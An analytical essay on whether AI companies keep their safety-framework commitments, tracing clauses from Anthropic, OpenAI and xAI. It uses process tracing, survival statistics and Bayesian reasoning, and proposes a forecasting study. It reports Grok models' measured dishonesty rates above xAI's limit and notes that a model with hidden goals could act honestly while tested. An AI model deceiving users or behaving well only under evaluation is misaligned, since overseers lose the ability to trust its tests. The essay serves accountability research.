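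Nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, but this one sets a deadline for hiring auditors, so a failure to hire them would be obvious within weeks. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Gallagher had already warned that audits achieve little if the standards are weak. She argued that an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic follows its compliance framework because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

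Some developers now let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, as it could METR's review of the August Risk Report. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

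Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly. Companies may respond by openly weakening commitments they would otherwise have quietly broken. Safety would then appear to be getting worse to someone who read only the frameworks, even though the texts were becoming a more accurate guide to what companies do.

### Whether liability makes promises firmer or vaguer

Early evidence suggests that companies respond to legal duties by covering more subjects in less precise terms. Microsoft moved to discussing its framework every twelve months, which is the minimum in SB 53 and the EU Code. That minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

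xAI's June 2026 revision is a more serious example, because xAI dropped its 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. In the new version, it instead applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security". The EU Code contains almost the same sentence. xAI seems to have adopted the regulator's language in place of a number that outsiders could check.

California and New York also let developers keep details from the public by redacting them for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so a court could still see a redacted promise. A commentator quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expects developers to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports.

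In other respects the law makes promises firmer. SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A voluntary framework could go years without anyone reporting whether the company had followed it. Each major release should now come with a public account, and the developer faces a penalty if that account misleads readers.

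If companies can be fined for breaking their promises but can choose what to promise, they can be expected to write vague promises. Europe partly avoids this by prescribing some of the content. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The AI Office can therefore ask xAI what replaced its limit on lying, and a signatory may violate the Code if it removes its numbers to avoid breaking a promise.

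## How to judge one commitment from its history

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI company usually cares about one promise, such as a promise to delay a dangerous model. They can learn more about whether the company would keep it by following that clause from its first publication to the latest occasion when it mattered than from averages over hundreds of commitments.

### Tracing the clause

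The first step is to copy the exact clause with its conditions and decide what would count as keeping it, before looking at what the company did. Summaries tend to make promises sound stricter than they are. OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, but people often describe it as a promise to pause. Someone who relied on that summary might see a breach in conduct that the clause allows.

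The next step is to find the clause in every version, including drafts and files that the company replaced under the same name. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. The April 2025 instruction to halt is stricter because it depends on what the model can do, regardless of its safeguards, but it is also looser because OpenAI can lift the halt by specifying a standard. Under Zhu's codebook, this mixed change would count as a weakening, but a reader judging a single clause can record both the tightening and the loosening.

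An analyst can put each edit on a timeline with the nearest trigger and the date when the company could first see that trigger coming. When the trigger's date is in dispute, the timeline should show a range of dates. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, but nearly two weeks earlier, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) had reported that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have crossed the company's red lines.

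Omissions in a company's account of each revision are easier to notice if you read the account and write down what it reveals about the clause before opening a redline. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers that the changelog in OpenAI's April 2025 framework was incomplete and that they should not rely on it.

A missing clause may have moved to another of the company's documents or to a section of non-binding recommendations, so it makes sense to search those before calling it deleted. Companies clearly announced only two of the eight relocations for which Zhu could check an account.

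The last step, checking the company's conduct, takes the most work. It involves listing every occasion when the clause fell due, including the uneventful ones, and noting what else could explain the company's behaviour each time.

### Clues that rule a commitment out and clues that nearly prove it

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a government's decision from a few documents. They use process tracing, which Barrett and Kreiss recommended for studying platforms. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for ranking clues, and Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* also sets them out. The examples here apply the tests to the claim that an AI commitment is load-bearing.

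| Test | If the commitment passes | If it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoop | The claim survives but is not proved | The claim is very unlikely | The company can tell when the trigger has occurred |
| Smoking gun | The claim is very likely | The claim is only slightly weaker | Records from the time show that managers wanted to release a model and held it back because of the clause |
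| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | The company has not weakened the wording |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is established | The claim is ruled out | Of two similar models with announced launch dates, the company delays only the one over the threshold |

Anthropic's sixfold testing buffer failed the hoop test in one domain because the company did not design its tests there to establish the buffer. No AI commitment has yet passed a doubly decisive test.

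The political scientist Mahoney points out that a strong test becomes weak when the facts are in doubt. A commitment would fail a hoop test if the company released a model in clear breach of its rule. But careful people disagree about whether OpenAI broke its rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so that release is closer to a straw-in-the-wind test.

How much outsiders can conclude from missing evidence depends on how likely they were to find it if it existed. A process-tracing briefing by TASO, a British research centre on higher education, repeats Bennett and Checkel's example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty, because a search would almost certainly find any coins. Likewise, if Anthropic published no Risk Report by its deadline, outsiders could conclude that it had missed the deadline. But if they found no public record of managers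 arguing about a threshold, they could conclude very little, because companies rarely publish such records.

### Why a long life says little

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying how long something lasts, often how long patients live after treatment. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the patient lived for at least, say, five years. They call this a *censored* case.

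A commitment that has never fallen due is censored in the same way. OpenAI's instruction to halt over biological weapons has been in its framework since April 2025, but nobody has seen the company apply it. The number of times the company has faced the trigger matters more than how long the sentence has lasted. If a company has kept a promise all ten times it fell due, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the promise has fallen due and been kept only once, the upper limit is 95%, and if it has never fallen due, there is no limit.

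A company's first change to a clause may be to loosen it or to delete it. Statisticians call these *competing risks*, because whichever happens first prevents the other from being the first change. Suppose a company loosens 40% of its intact commitments each year and deletes 20%. Of 100 commitments, it deletes 20 in the first year and eight of the 40 still intact in the second, or 28 in all. An analyst who treated the loosened commitments as censored would estimate that 36% had been deleted, because that method assumes they remained available to delete.

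By Zhu's count, in December 2025 xAI weakened, removed or relocated one of the 43 commitments in its August framework, and in June 2026 it did so to 24 of 48. Multiplying the two survival rates (98% and 50%) suggests that an August commitment had roughly a 49% chance of getting through both revisions intact, so the loss of any one clause in those ten months was unremarkable. This estimate assumes that the commitments xAI added in December fared no differently from the rest.

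Standard survival methods assume that the cases that drop out resemble the ones that stay. AI commitments probably violate this assumption, because companies have the most reason to rewrite a promise when its trigger is near. Suppose 20 commitments are approaching their triggers, and the company rewrites 12, keeps seven and breaks one. It has then kept 88% of the eight commitments that fell due, but only 35% of the original 20.

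### How far each clue should move a reader

A reader can combine clues with Bayes' rule by expressing the initial belief as odds, then multiplying by how many times more likely each clue is if the commitment is load-bearing than if it is ceremonial. All the probabilities below are invented, although the first row is set close to the 57% of commitments that companies left unweakened at a typical revision in Zhu's sample. The other rows assume that the trigger has occurred.

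| Clue | Chance if load-bearing | Chance if ceremonial | Ratio | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company does not weaken the clause in a revision | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 52% | 21% |
| The company gives up three months of sales to comply | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| The company clearly breaks the clause | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 8% | 2% |

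A reader would need to see about 34 revisions that don't weaken a clause to learn as much as from one case where the company made a sacrifice to comply with it. Even that estimate holds only if each revision is independent evidence. In practice, a company often leaves a clause alone several times for the same reason, for example because nobody has thought about it.

The costly act is strong evidence only because the example assumes it is rare among ceremonial commitments. If the company had a 20% chance of delaying anyway, out of ordinary caution, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and a reader who started at 50% would end at 67%. Estimating that chance is usually the hardest part of judging a real case.

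### Verdicts on four clauses

| Clause | What happened to the wording | Did it fall due? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards | Misuse protections kept; security standard narrowed | Yes, from May 2025 | Probably load-bearing at a moderate cost |
| Anthropic's former pause clause | Loosened, then removed in February 2026 | No | Not durable; never tested |
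| OpenAI's halt at Critical | Changed in both directions in April 2025; unchanged since | Yes, in August 2026 | Partly load-bearing |
| xAI's dishonesty threshold | Unchanged for ten months, then removed | Yes, at each release | Ceremonial |

Anthropic built its safeguards against biological weapons, activated them without proof that it had to, and kept its promise to maintain them when it gave up other promises. According to Karnofsky, its staff also used the policy to resist proposals to weaken the safeguards. This would be nearly conclusive evidence of a durable commitment if it came from records made at the time rather than an employee's recollection. The eleven-month gap in the classifiers counts against Anthropic's diligence more than its intentions, because the company disclosed the gap itself.

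A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt the verdict, because Anthropic might have built similar filters anyway to avoid the scandal of helping a terrorist. The safeguards were also ready in time, so the promise never delayed a launch. The sceptic would change their mind if Anthropic held back a profitable model because its filters were not good enough.

Anthropic removed its former pause clause before anyone could observe whether the company would obey it. The removal shows that the clause was not durable, but not whether it changed the company's conduct. Two readers who agree on every date could still disagree about that, because one may count the security work and the pressure on staff as changes in conduct, while the other may count only a pause.

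Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases of new advanced models suggests that the company was more willing to pause than critics thought. But it also suggests that Anthropic can pause without a firm promise to do so, so even a pause under the old policy might not have shown that the clause caused it.

The strictest controls on Astra followed OpenAI's finding that the model might be Critical, but the two-week training pause seems to have started earlier. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI explained the Critical threshold and cited its framework as a guide, but did not mention the framework's instruction to halt at Critical. The omission is slight evidence against the clause itself having driven the decision.

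One careful reader will take "halt further development" literally and conclude that OpenAI broke the promise by continuing some work on Astra. Another will point to the word "specified" and conclude that the new controls satisfied the promise. They may also disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the clause. Suppose both start at 50% and treat OpenAI's response as equivalent to the costly compliance in the invented example. A reader who sees a 2% chance of the same response without the clause ends at 95%, and one who sees a 20% chance ends at 67%.

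Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last long enough to be tested again. In September, OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Such a rule would apply much more often than the halt, but a company can produce a document without stopping anything. If OpenAI replaces the halt with this rule, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the commitment became stronger.

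**xAI's dishonesty threshold** is the clearest of the four cases because the 50% limit on MASK applied every time xAI deployed a model. The scores come from xAI's own reports, and those for Grok 4.1 are cited through The Decoder's article *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

| Model | Released | Dishonesty rate | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
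| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | By April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

xAI's defence of the first breach was that the model was meant for coding, but xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also acknowledges that it can serve as a general-purpose chat model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the criterion contained no exception for a model's intended use.

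According to TASO, Bennett and Checkel recommend that people who change a hypothesis to explain away awkward evidence test the new version on new evidence, to avoid a "just so" story. If the limit covered only general assistants, as this defence claims, xAI should have applied it to Grok 4 Fast, which ran on the social network X. But three weeks after the coding model, xAI released Grok 4 Fast with a mode that broke the limit.

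xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains further evidence. xAI found that adding a short instruction to be truthful would cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. The card reports that the deployed system prompt did not explicitly tell the model to avoid deception, although elsewhere it describes such an instruction as a measure xAI had implemented. The framework had also promised an instruction of this kind. If xAI did leave it out, it passed up a nearly free way to get closer to its own limit.

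xAI also did not compare the scores with the limit in its reports on Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast or Grok 4.20. A company that used the limit to decide on releases would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

The text history would have misled anyone who relied on it. xAI (2025) repeated the threshold word for word in December, after both breaches. xAI (2026) dropped it the following June, less than three months after xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a score well inside the limit. xAI kept the clause while breaking it and dropped it once it had become easy to meet. Critics would expect the opposite from a company abandoning a commitment because it was hard to meet.

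The limit may have encouraged xAI to make later models more honest, though xAI tentatively attributes the improvement to Grok 4.20 following instructions better. The AI Lab Watch post separately objects that MASK has little to do with the danger of losing control of a model, because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly during a test. Even perfect compliance with the threshold would have done little to reduce that risk.

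### A forecasting study

The main disagreement these cases leave is whether a clause's revision history helps predict what the company will do when the clause falls due. Researchers could test this by collecting forecasts now, before anyone knows the outcomes.

A forecasting test would begin with a public list of live commitments, a saved copy of each text, and written rules for deciding whether a trigger has occurred and whether the company has complied. One group of forecasters would receive each clause's full revision history, along with the company's past conduct and the likely cost of compliance. The baseline would be a formula using only the conduct and the cost. For each commitment, every forecaster and the formula would predict whether the company will weaken it before the trigger occurs, and whether the company will do what it promised if the trigger occurs first.

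For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that OpenAI's next framework will still contain an instruction to halt at Critical, and the chance that OpenAI would stop training a model within a week of classifying it as Critical for biological weapons.

The researchers could grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the company complies and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. A baseline forecast of 50% every time would score 0.25.

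The number of events needed depends on how much the revision history helps forecasters. The estimates below compare that 50% baseline with forecasters who are as confident as they are accurate. Each is the number of events that would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes that costly moments continue at the recent rate of about six in 19 months.

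| How often forecasters with the history are right | Events needed | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | About 165 | More than 40 years |
| 80% | About 56 | About 15 years |
| 90% | About 18 | About 5 years |

The study would need more events if the baseline were better, because there would be less room for improvement, or if several triggers came from the same company, because those are not independent. Researchers could collect enough events sooner by including commitments that are easy to keep, such as publishing a report on time. But they would have to score these separately, because a method that predicts whether a company will publish a report on time may not predict whether it will delay a product. A small study could still show within a few years whether revision histories are highly informative, but it could not rule out a modest benefit.

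Companies could game the study in several ways. They could publish many easy promises to build a good record, so the researchers should choose the commitments themselves. They could rewrite a clause shortly before it fell due, so the study should score early weakening as an outcome rather than drop the case. Vague wording would make breaches hard to prove, so the researchers should publish the share of each company's commitments that they could not judge.

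A company could evade a commitment most effectively by denying that its trigger had occurred. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI should not certify its own thresholds. It objects that outside organisations tested OpenAI's models for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. It tentatively suggests instead requiring a halt when METR estimates that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. The post admits the two-month figure is arbitrary, but a study could use a measure like this to determine when a trigger occurred without relying on the company.

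Publishing the forecasts could also change the outcomes. A company that saw forecasters give it a 10% chance of keeping a promise might keep it to prove them wrong, which would be good for safety but would spoil the comparison. The researchers could avoid this by keeping individual forecasts secret until each trigger had occurred. At the start they would publish only a hash of the file, so that they could later prove they had not altered it.
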